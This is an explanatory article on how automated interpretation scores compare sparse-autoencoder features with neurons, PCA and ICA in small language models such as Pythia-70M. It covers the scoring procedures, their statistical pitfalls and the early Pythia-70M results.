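# Comparing interpretability features by automated interpretation scores on small language models such as Pythia-70M

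## Features, sparse autoencoders and the Pythia models

Automated interpretation scores measure how well a machine-written explanation of some part of a language model predicts when that part is active. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use these scores to compare methods for splitting a model's internal activity into units called features. Many of these comparisons, including early and influential ones, used small open models such as Pythia-70M, which has about 70 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The reported differences between methods are often slight. How much these differences mean depends partly on statistics, but first on what a feature is, how each method produces features, and what kind of model they come from.

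### Inside a transformer

A language model predicts each token in a text from the ones before it. Tokens are the words and fragments of words into which software cuts the text. Pythia, like most language models, is a transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture as a running sum. The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Each layer then computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. The running vector is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention moves information between token positions, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. The intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a text are its activations.

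An MLP expands its input into a longer list of numbers, passes each of them through a simple nonlinear function, and shrinks the list again. The entries of the long list are its neurons. There are typically four times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions, so a model with a residual stream of width 512 has 2,048 in each MLP. Because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, there is some incentive during training to align meaningful quantities with single neurons. There is no such incentive in the residual stream, because rotating its coordinates, along with every matrix that touches them, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates that the architecture singles out. Comparisons of features often use the residual stream anyway, and in that setting "neuron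 basis" just means the raw coordinates. Theory gives little reason to expect those coordinates to be readable, so they are a weak baseline.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one kind of input, which makes them inconvenient units of analysis. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons make it hard to trace a computation. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations.

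The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network could therefore represent far more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, the features interfere, and activity along one direction looks like faint activity along its neighbours. If features are sparse, meaning that each is seldom active, they are rarely active together and interfere little. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a toy network that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs, and at 90%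 it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argues by the pigeonhole principle that if a layer represents many more features than it has neurons, the average neuron must respond to several features. The paper also presents what it describes as the first case of superposition across neurons in a real language model. Several neurons each respond to a word pair such as "social security" and to a mix of other things. These other things do not overlap between neurons, so only the word pair activates all of the neurons together.

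Superposition probably doesn't fully explain why neurons are polysemantic, though. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example in which a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that context's token perfectly and splits its probability evenly among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so the model predicts better with a polysemantic neuron.

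There is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three candidates (any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, or a property to which a large enough network would devote a neuron) and tentatively prefer the last. The literature on scoring uses a less demanding definition, in which a feature is a number computed from the activations at each token, usually the strength of one direction, that somebody proposes as a unit of interpretation. This definition doesn't require that the model itself use that unit.

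### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this version, mostly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-410M:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

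x̂ = Mᵀc

Here x is the activation vector at one token, which has 512 numbers for Pythia-70M. The matrix M has one row per feature, and each row is a direction in the same 512-dimensional space. Multiplying M by x measures how far x points along each of those directions. The vector b adds a learned offset to each result, and a negative offset acts as a threshold. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero, which gives c, the list of feature activations. The second equation adds the directions together, each weighted by its activation, to give x̂, the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. The rows of M form the dictionary. With twice as many features as dimensions, a dictionary for Pythia-70M has 1,024 entries, so its directions cannot all be perpendicular to one another.

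Training looks for the M and b that make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the feature activations multiplied by a constant, α, which penalises activation and so favours reconstructions that use few features. Without this penalty, a dictionary with more features than dimensions could reconstruct x in countless ways, and nothing would favour an interpretable one. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of every row of M at one, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by lengthening the rows and lowering the activations to match.

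α has to be chosen carefully. Researchers at the AI company Conjecture made artificial activation vectors by mixing known directions, then checked whether an SAE could recover those directions (Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*). It could, for values of α within a range of almost a factor of ten. Above that range too few features were active, and below it too many. Reconstruction error alone did not reveal the problem, because an SAE with too small a penalty reconstructed the data well from the wrong directions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary that uses one feature per token, which could reconstruct everything perfectly but have no structure.

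Nobody has a list of the true directions in a real language model, if there are any, and the training loss cannot show whether a dictionary is good. This is a large part of why researchers turned to interpretation scores. Reconstruction still matters as a check on what a dictionary leaves out. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's output, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. A dictionary with readable features may therefore still miss much of the model's activity.

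Comparisons often include two later designs, TopK SAEs and transcoders. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need the α term, whose side effect is to shrink all activations towards zero. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses TopK SAEs to avoid that shrinkage, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a variant that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) studies transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input through a wide, sparse layer, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) are very wide, with 163,840 features each.

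### Other ways to get features

The neuron basis is the simplest alternative to an SAE and requires no learning. Random directions also require no learning, and they are the more informative control because their scores must come from the text and the scoring procedure, not from a discovery about the model.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the distribution of activations is as far as possible from a bell curve. The reasoning is that a sum of many independent influences tends towards a bell curve, so a direction with mostly tiny values and a few huge ones is more likely to have a single cause. Conjecture notes that dimensionality-reduction methods such as PCA find at most as many directions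 as the space has dimensions. The limit for Pythia-70M's residual stream is therefore 512, which is too few if the superposition hypothesis is right.

To make the comparison fairer, Cunningham and colleagues set negative activations to zero for random directions and the neuron basis, since the ReLU in an SAE never outputs negative values. They ran PCA on as much data as the SAEs, but ICA converged so slowly that they used only about 4 million residual-stream activations for it, compared with the 5 to 50 million they report for training SAEs.

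### The Pythia suite

EleutherAI, an open research group, built Pythia for the scientific study of language models. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained two models at each of eight sizes, one on the Pile, a public collection of English-language text, and the other on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Models trained on the same version of the data received it in the same order, and the team released 154 checkpoints (saved intermediate states) for each model.

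| Model | Layers | Residual width | Parameters outside the embeddings | GPU-hours to train | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 18.9 million | 510 | 18.5% |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 85.1 million | 1,030 | 32.8% |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 302 million | 2,540 | 51.6% |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 806 million | 4,830 | 56.2% |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 1.21 billion | 7,120 | 61.6% |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 2.52 billion | 14,240 | 64.7% |
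| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 6.44 billion | 33,500 | 67.3% |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 11.3 billion | 72,300 | 70.5% |

Only 18.9 million of Pythia-70M's roughly 70 million parameters are in its six layers. The rest are in the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens. It is also a poor language model. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, it gets fewer than one in five right. On WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers and guessing would score about 50%, it scores 52.8%.

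Pythia-70M is attractive because experiments on it take little compute. Cunningham and colleagues could train an SAE in under an hour on a single graphics card, so a student could train dictionaries for all six layers at several settings of α. By contrast, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from a single layer of GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. They also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. Pythia is also open, so anyone can download its weights, train a dictionary on the text the model learned from, and check someone else's result. Bricken and colleagues, who worked on their own one-layer transformer, add that a small model probably has fewer features, so a modest dictionary might cover most of them.

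They also acknowledge that results from such a simple model may not carry over to deeper ones. Pythia is further limited because Biderman and colleagues trained only one model per size and dataset, having estimated that 25 repetitions from different random starting points would cost about $10 million. Findings about Pythia-70M therefore come from a single trained network, and we can't tell from that network alone how much of a gap between two methods is specific to it.

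### Four meanings of "feature quality"

When a paper claims that one method finds better features than another, "better" may mean that the features are easy to describe, that each responds to only one thing, that they play a causal part in the model's computation, or that they are useful for some task. A feature can easily have one of these properties and lack another.

A feature can be easy to describe, in that a short explanation tells a reader when it will be active, without being monosemantic, which means responding to only one thing. Cunningham and colleagues list scores for the first five features in a Pythia-70M dictionary. The highest score, 0.57, went to a feature whose explanation names the number 5 and, at lower strength, personal names and some nouns. To establish that a feature responds to one thing, Bricken and colleagues check whether the supposed context is present whenever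 the feature is active (specificity) and whether the feature is active whenever the context is present (sensitivity). Text in Arabic script made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one feature was active, which is strong specificity. The feature's sensitivity was weaker, because it missed the common prefix "al-", which activated a different feature.

Neither property guarantees that a feature plays a causal role in the model. An SAE learns from activations alone, so it could pick up a pattern in the text that the model never uses. Researchers have to intervene on the model to find out. Cunningham and colleagues removed a feature that was active on apostrophes, and this mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as expected. Usefulness depends on the task. Gao and colleagues measured how well the best single feature in a dictionary could do each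 of 61 classification tasks, such as identifying sentiment or language. They acknowledge that this test favours features the experimenters thought of in advance.

Improving one of these measures can worsen another. Gao and colleagues found that allowing more features to be active at once in their SAEs made the features harder to explain by simple token patterns, but improved results on the classification tasks and made the effects of removing a single feature more concentrated. A dictionary chosen because its features are easy to describe could therefore do worse on the other two measures.

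Automated interpretation scores most directly measure how easily a feature can be described, because they depend on how well a written explanation predicts the feature's activity. Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE features in Pythia-70M scored higher than neurons. A low score may be a sign that a feature is polysemantic, since a mix of unrelated inputs is hard to describe in a sentence, but it may equally mean that the explanation was poor. The basic procedure gives no direct evidence about a feature's causal role, because it doesn't change anything inside the model.

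## How an automated interpretation score is calculated

Most automated interpretation scores follow a procedure that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They had GPT-4 write a short explanation for every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, then measured how well GPT-4 could use each explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text. Researchers soon applied the procedure to SAE features, and some later replaced the prediction task with tasks that take less compute.

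### From passages to a correlation

The procedure involves a subject model, which is the model under study, an explainer and a scorer. Bills and colleagues call the scorer a simulator because it imitates the neuron. GPT-4 filled both the second and third roles, but as scorer it worked from the explanation and the text, without the true activations. For one feature, the steps are:

1. Run many passages of text through the subject model and record the feature's activation at every token.
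2. Show the explainer some passages on which the feature is highly active, along with the activations, and ask for a short description of what the feature responds to.
3. Give the scorer the description and a different set of passages, and have it predict the feature's activation at every token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), Bills and colleagues used highly activating passages in step 2 because these led to better explanations than random passages did. Later descriptions of the original settings differ. The course notes give 50,000 passages, with the top 20 used for explanation. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) gives 60,000 passages of 64 tokens each, with the top five shown to the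 explainer.

The result of step 4 is the simulation score. It is an ordinary Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(a − μ)(â − μ̂) / √[Σ(a − μ)² × Σ(â − μ̂)²]

In this formula, a is the true activation at a token, â is the predicted activation, and μ and μ̂ are their averages. The sums run over all tokens in the scoring passages. The numerator is large when the predictions are above average at the same tokens as the true activations, and the denominator keeps the score between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means the predictions and activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and guessing gives a score of about 0.

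Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves r unchanged, so the predictions don't need to be in the same units as the subject model's activations. The square of r is the share of the variance in the activations that the predictions account for after the best rescaling and shift. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 64% of the variance, and a score of 0.15 to about 2%.

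Simulation is easier with a scorer whose output probabilities are available, because the prediction for a token can then be an average over several activation levels, weighted by the probability the scorer assigns to each. Lee and colleagues could not use GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface did not give them its token probabilities, so they used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct instead.

To test explanations against a neuron's causal role as well, Bills and colleagues defined an ablation score. They replaced the neuron's true activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed:

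ablation score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(mean)

D(predicted) is the average change in the model's output probabilities after this replacement, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. D(mean) is the same measure when the neuron is instead fixed at its average activation. The score is 1 if the predicted activations leave the model's output unchanged, and 0 if they change it as much as the average activation does. Atkinson and Feucht call this method the gold standard but note that it takes a lot of compute. Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

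### The first results, on GPT-2 XL

Most of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI's announcement of the same title says that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Scores were also lower in later layers. In layer 10 of 48, the average was 0.147, even on passages chosen partly for high activation.

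Atkinson and Feucht write that scores "plummet" as the subject model grows, and OpenAI suggests this may be because later layers are harder to explain. If the trend holds for other model families, Pythia-70M, which has six layers, is an unusually favourable subject.

Bills and colleagues also hired contractors to write explanations, and these were better than GPT-4's, so some of the low scores were due to the explainer. Stronger explainers raised the average score, but slowly. GPT-4 was also worse than humans at the scorer's task, predicting activations from an explanation. The team worried that an explanation might help GPT-4 predict activations in a way human readers could not follow, so they checked which explanations people preferred. People preferred the higher-scoring ones. By 2024, EleutherAI reported that explanations by language models were similar to those by humans. Its work concerned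 SAE features, however, so the two findings don't clearly show a change over time.

### How top-and-random scoring can mislead

Most features are rarely active, so random passages, though seemingly the fairest choice for step 3, may contain no active tokens. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 1,000, and the scoring set consists of ten random passages of 64 tokens. If the active tokens are scattered independently through the text, more than half of such sets will contain none, and the correlation will be undefined.

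Bills and colleagues therefore also reported top-and-random scores, which mix highly activating passages with random ones so that there is always some activity to predict. This also makes the test more lenient towards polysemantic neurons, because a neuron's top passages may illustrate only one of its meanings. Atkinson and Feucht describe the top-and-random score as a way to validate the method under the assumption that polysemanticity is already solved.

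The mixture introduces another problem. Activations are much higher in the top passages than in the random ones, so a scorer can earn a high correlation by working out which passages are which, without knowing what the feature responds to inside them. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, uses a standard statistical identity to separate these two abilities:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

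The symbols have the following meanings:

- r_w is the correlation within passages. To calculate it, subtract from each true activation the average for its passage, do the same for the predictions, and correlate what remains.
- r_b is the correlation between passages, which compares each passage's true average activation with its predicted average. Longer passages count for more.
- η² is the share of the variance in the true activations that comes from differences between passage averages, and η is its square root.
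- η̂ is the same quantity as η, calculated from the predictions.

The first term of the equation is how much predicting the right tokens within a passage adds to the score, and the second is how much predicting the right overall activation level for each passage adds. A small example shows how much the second term can raise a score.

| | Top passage | Random passage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True activations | 8, 10, 8, 10 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | |
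| Prediction A | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.98 |
| Prediction B | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.17 |

The eight true activations have an average of 4.75, and their squared distances from it add up to 149.5. If each activation is replaced with the average of its own passage, 9 or 0.5, the sum is 144.5. So η² is 144.5/149.5, or about 0.97. Prediction A is the same for every token in a passage, which makes the first term zero and η̂ equal to 1. It also puts the passages in the right order, which is enough to make r_b equal to 1 because there are only two. The score is therefore η, or √(144.5/149.5) ≈ 0.98, even though prediction A captures none of the variation in activation between tokens within a passage.

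Prediction B gets the alternation right in both passages, with an r_w of 0.95, but it predicts the same average for each, so η̂ and the second term are both zero. Because only 3% of the variance lies within passages, the score is 0.17. An interpretability researcher might well learn more from the explanation behind prediction B than from the one behind prediction A.

Real data are less extreme, but the problem remains. Chen calculated η for 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons in OpenAI's release and found an average of 0.288. A neuron with that value has only about 8% of its variance between passages. Even so, predicting each passage's true average for every token would score 0.288 on average, well above the 0.160 that GPT-4's published predictions achieved. GPT-4's predictions had some skill at the token level, with an average r_w of 0.143, but the overall score could not have shown that.

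The decomposition also shows where a small difference between two scores comes from. Chen gave the same 400 neurons and explanations to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers. Jev scored 0.197, 0.037 higher than GPT-4. Of that lead, 0.010 came from within passages and 0.027 from between them, so most of Jev's apparent advantage was in telling active passages from inactive ones. Top-and-random scoring misled researchers in a similar way in an early comparison on Pythia-70M. Chen recommends reporting the within-passage part of the score separately, which requires no further queries to a language model.

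### Detection, fuzzing, purity and ratings

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to make a prediction for every token. For most later scores, the scorer gives only one answer per passage. These scores differ in what the scorer judges and in the result it would get by guessing.

| Score | The scorer's task | Scale | Chance level | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation at each token | −1 to 1 | 0 | One per token |
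| Detection | Judge whether the feature is active in a passage | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | One per passage |
| Fuzzing | Judge whether the marked tokens fit the explanation | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | One per passage |
| Purity | Label passages for the described concept | 0 to 1 | Roughly the share of passages with the concept | One per passage |
| SAEBench accuracy | Predict which held-out passages activate the feature | 0 to 1 | Depends on the mix of passages | One per passage |
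| Rubric rating | Grade the feature or explanation against written criteria | Set by the rubric | Not fixed | As few as one per feature |

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) added detection and fuzzing to the original procedure. In detection, the scorer is given the explanation and an unmarked passage and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. This test is coarse because an explanation that names the general topic may pick out the same passages as one that names the exact word on which the feature fires, in which case both would get a perfect score.

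Fuzzing restores some of the token-level information. The scorer sees five passages at a time, each with certain tokens marked, and returns a 1 for a passage if every marked token is an example of what the explanation describes, and a 0 otherwise. One worked example in Paulo and colleagues' prompt uses a feature for positions in American football, particularly the tight end. A sentence with "tight end" marked gets a 1, but another sentence about football gets a 0 because its marked tokens are "about" and "men".

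*Group-SAE* (2024) describes fuzzing as closely mirroring simulation because fuzzing works on tokens. The tasks are similar, but the two scores do not always rank features the same way. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compared two SAE designs on Pythia-160M and found that their scores differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but only 0.01 on fuzzing. Fuzzing scores also depend on how the experimenter places the marks, and in some datasets a simple rule about the marks scores well without using the explanation.

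Papers turn these yes-or-no answers into a number in different ways. Chen uses balanced accuracy, which averages the scorer's success rate on active passages with its success rate on inactive ones:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected)

A scorer that always answers "yes" is right on every active passage and wrong on every inactive one, so it scores 0.5. Van der Ben and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the scorer gives a randomly chosen active passage a higher value than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting half. When the scorer can only answer yes or no, the two measures are equal.

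Plain accuracy doesn't have this fixed chance level, which complicates the score in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of standard tests for SAEs. A language model writes a description of a feature from example passages, then uses it to predict which passages in a held-out set activate the feature. The score is the fraction of predictions that are correct. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the score in words as average precision, which is a different statistic, but the formula it gives is accuracy.

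If ten of 14 held-out passages are inactive, a judge that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 71%. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, the same judge would get 50%. So a score of 75% could be close to useless or fairly good, depending on the mixture. The same caution applies to the prediction accuracies of 71.6% to 79.5% that *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports for ordinary SAEs on the 12 layers of Pythia-160M. Differences between such scores are meaningful only if the test sets have the same composition.

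Purity reverses the direction of the test by checking whether the feature's highest activations fall on passages that contain the concept in the explanation. The scorer first labels natural passages 0, 1 or 2 for that concept. Van der Ben and colleagues summarise the result as average precision. To calculate this, the experimenter ranks the passages from highest to lowest activation. At each passage that contains the concept, they work out what fraction of the passages so far contain it, and then they average these fractions. If the concept appears in the first, second and fifth of five passages, the fractions are 1, 1 and 3/5, and the average precision is 0.87. A random ranking would score roughly the share of passages that contain the concept, so the chance level is higher for common concepts than for rare ones.

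Some evaluations ask a language model to grade a feature or its explanation against a written rubric instead of testing predictions. For example, the model might rate from 1 to 5 how well the explanation fits the feature's top passages. This can take a single query per feature, but there is no right answer to check a grade against and no fixed chance level. To interpret an average of 3.8, evaluators need to grade something known to be bad for comparison, such as explanations written for other features.

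The score also depends on the rubric and the rule for combining grades. Wang and colleagues used the AxBench benchmark to test how well features can steer a model's output. In AxBench, a language model gives the steered text separate grades of 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the intended concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the final score 0, whereas the simple average of 2, 2 and 0 would be about 1.33.

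Grades can also bunch together near the top of the scale. Lee and colleagues rated explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which of five prompts had produced each one. When GPT-4 was the explainer, the averages for all five prompts were between 4.27 and 4.40, which left little room for any prompt to stand out. These were human ratings, but a language model's ratings on the same scale may bunch together too.

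Researchers have moved away from simulation largely because of its cost. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features with its newer pipeline would cost about $1,300 using the open model Llama 3.1, or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. This lowers the cost per feature from about 13 cents to less than one cent. Researchers can therefore score more features, which reduces the random error in an average score but not a bias that affects every feature.

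### Bad descriptions of good features

A low score may reflect an unclear feature, a poor explanation, a weak scorer or an unrepresentative set of passages. In *FADE: Why Bad Descriptions Happen to Good Features*, Puri and colleagues (2025) warn that methods relying on a single measure, such as simulation, often give incomplete or misleading descriptions. They instead use four measures: clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness. These cover the quality of the description, how the feature reacts to instances of the described concept, and the feature's causal role in the model's output. They also found that larger explainers and more examples in the prompt improved the descriptions, although neither changes the feature itself.

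Lee and colleagues measured how much the explainer's prompt can affect the score. The original prompt interleaves every token with its activation, which makes it long and hard to follow. Their simplest alternative shows the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, this change raised the average simulation score on a random sample of GPT-2 XL neurons from 0.096 to 0.125, each with a standard error of at most about 0.004. The neurons and the scorer stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from better explanations. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the averages were 0.121 and 0.124, which is not a significant difference.

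Their experiment also shows that the way researchers select features can bias a comparison of prompts. With GPT-4, the original prompt did best on neurons that already had high scores, but this advantage disappeared on randomly chosen neurons. The high scores had come from GPT-4 using the original prompt, so the sample favoured neurons that this combination happened to explain well.

Researchers can isolate the explainer's skill by testing it on features with a known explanation. Bills and colleagues built "neuron puzzles", which are artificial activation patterns that follow a rule chosen in advance. If the explainer misses the rule, the error comes from the explainer, not the feature. Lee and colleagues found that their simplest prompt also brought the explanations closer to the true rules, but with only 19 puzzles, the improvement was of borderline statistical significance.

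The choice of scorer can make an even larger difference. Chen gave Jev and an open 8-billion-parameter Llama model the same explanations and passages for 49 SAE features. The average score was 0.331 with Jev and 0.194 with the Llama model. Someone who saw only the Llama model's score might conclude that the features were much harder to describe than Jev's score suggests.

The choice of passages affects which explanations score well. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which studies neurons in vision networks, points out that many evaluations check only whether an explanation matches the inputs that activate a neuron most. This ignores weaker activations, as well as inputs that match the explanation but leave the neuron inactive. An explanation as broad as "English text" could pass such a test for a neuron that responds only to legal terms. Adding random passages penalises overly broad explanations,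 but the size of the penalty depends on how many of those passages match the explanation.

Low scores sometimes reflect the features being scored, however, and not just the language models that explain and score them. Bills and colleagues also searched GPT-2 XL's activations for directions that would be easy to explain. They started from a random direction, generated an explanation, adjusted the direction to better fit the scorer's predictions, and repeated these steps. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. The procedure can therefore produce high scores, and much of the difference must come from the directions. However, the search optimised the same score that it reported, so its success is not evidence that GPT-2 XL uses those directions in its own computation.

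Raw scores from different papers are hard to compare. Van der Ben and colleagues report average simulation scores of 0.567 to 0.705 for SAE features in Pythia-160M, depending on the source of the text. These scores are several times the average for GPT-2 XL's layer-10 neurons, but the two studies used different subject models, kinds of feature, explainers, scorers and passages, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much each difference contributed.

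A single study can use the same explainer, scorer and rules for choosing passages for every method it compares. Any weakness in them then affects every method, but not necessarily equally. For example, an explainer that names individual words well but describes abstract contexts poorly would favour the method with more single-word features, even if a careful human reader found the other method's features just as clear.

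## Sparse autoencoders against neurons, PCA and ICA on Pythia-70M

Cunningham and colleagues ran two rounds of experiments in 2023 that set the pattern for later comparisons. In July, they compared SAE features with neurons, random directions, PCA and ICA in one MLP layer of Pythia-70M and at one point in its residual stream. In September, they extended the comparison to the residual stream in all six layers. SAE features scored higher in most of these tests, but their lead varied a great deal with the layer and the choice of scoring passages. The final version of the paper, published at ICLR in 2024, lists Robert Huben first, so some later papers cite the work under his name.

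### How the team scored each feature

Both rounds used OpenAI's procedure with small samples. The team cut one 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web text, and recorded each feature's activation at every token. Taking only one fragment per line kept the examples varied, since fragments from the same document would share a topic that could easily be mistaken for what the feature responds to.

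The team then picked the 20 fragments with the highest activation. They gave GPT-4 five of these, with their activations rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and had it write an explanation. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict activations on five other highly activating fragments and five random ones. The team used GPT-3.5 for this step because, like Lee and colleagues, they couldn't get token probabilities for GPT-4. Each score comes from ten fragments, or 640 tokens.

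Two rules in this procedure affect the methods differently. Cunningham and colleagues used a random fragment only if the feature's activation varied within it, since a correlation is undefined otherwise, and they skipped any feature whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments. These rules have little effect on a raw coordinate of the residual stream, which takes a different value at nearly every token. But an SAE feature is zero most of the time, so the first rule ensures that its "random" fragments always contain at least one token that activates it, and the second removes the rarest SAE features from the comparison.

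### A clear lead in an MLP layer

The July test on MLP activations used layer 1, the second of Pythia-70M's six layers (numbering starts at 0). The SAE had 2,048 features, as many as the layer has neurons, and was the only MLP dictionary the team had tested in this way. The team scored between 40 and 150 features per method and plotted each method's average score with a 95% confidence interval, which indicates how much the average might change with a different sample of features from the same dictionary.

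On top-and-random scoring, the SAE features did clearly better than neurons and random directions, while PCA and ICA did no better than neurons. The SAE features' lead over neurons is notable because MLP neurons are a stronger baseline than the raw coordinates of the residual stream.

Some of the SAE features might have scored higher with better explanations. One scored 0.38 with an explanation about the dollar sign in financial data. In a passage with prices in three currencies, it activated at 5.5 on the pound sign, 4.9 on the dollar sign, 3.7 on the euro sign, and zero on the digits around them. GPT-4 had described the feature too narrowly, and an explanation covering currency symbols in general would probably have predicted its activations better.

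In the September results for MLP layers, Cunningham and colleagues again found many features that were more interpretable than neurons, but many others were dead, meaning they never activated on any of the text. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score, and an average score would cover only those features. Using separate matrices for the encoder and decoder, instead of one for both, reduced the number of dead features, but the team still couldn't reliably train MLP dictionaries with more live features than neurons.

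Later work also includes more favorable results for neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and they use neurons to trace circuits, the groups of connected components that produce a particular behavior. This result is compatible with the lower interpretation scores for neurons in Pythia-70M, because it concerns how many units a researcher needs to account for a behavior, and the neurons in a small circuit could still be hard to describe one by one.

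### A tie in the residual stream

In the second July test, on the residual stream at layer 2, the SAE features averaged no higher than the raw coordinates on top-and-random scoring, which the team had not expected. The coordinates also scored higher than random directions and than the MLP neurons had, although they should be a weak baseline.

The team then calculated separate scores for the top fragments and the random fragments. SAE features beat every baseline on both. They could still tie on the combined score because it also rewards telling the two kinds of fragment apart. Some residual stream coordinates stay high throughout a fragment. A few, for example, are high in text made up largely of numbers, and GPT-4 explained them in terms of numbers and lists. With that explanation, GPT-3.5 could predict which fragments would have high activations, but not which tokens within them. Chen's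 decomposition counts this kind of success in its between-passage term.

In July, the team chose the top fragments by average activation over all 64 tokens. This probably made the problem worse, because it favours fragments where activation stays high throughout over those where the feature responds strongly to a single word.

The team concluded that the tie was misleading and that the learned features were clearly more interpretable within a fragment. The explanation is plausible, and Chen's work supports the mechanism, but the team argued for the separate scores only after seeing that the combined score showed no advantage. They had relied on the combined score, OpenAI's main measure, for their headline result in the MLP layer. Researchers with three scores to choose from can favour the one that supports their hypothesis, even in good faith. The separate scores also have weaknesses, since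 top fragments alone don't penalise overly broad explanations and random fragments contain few strong activations.

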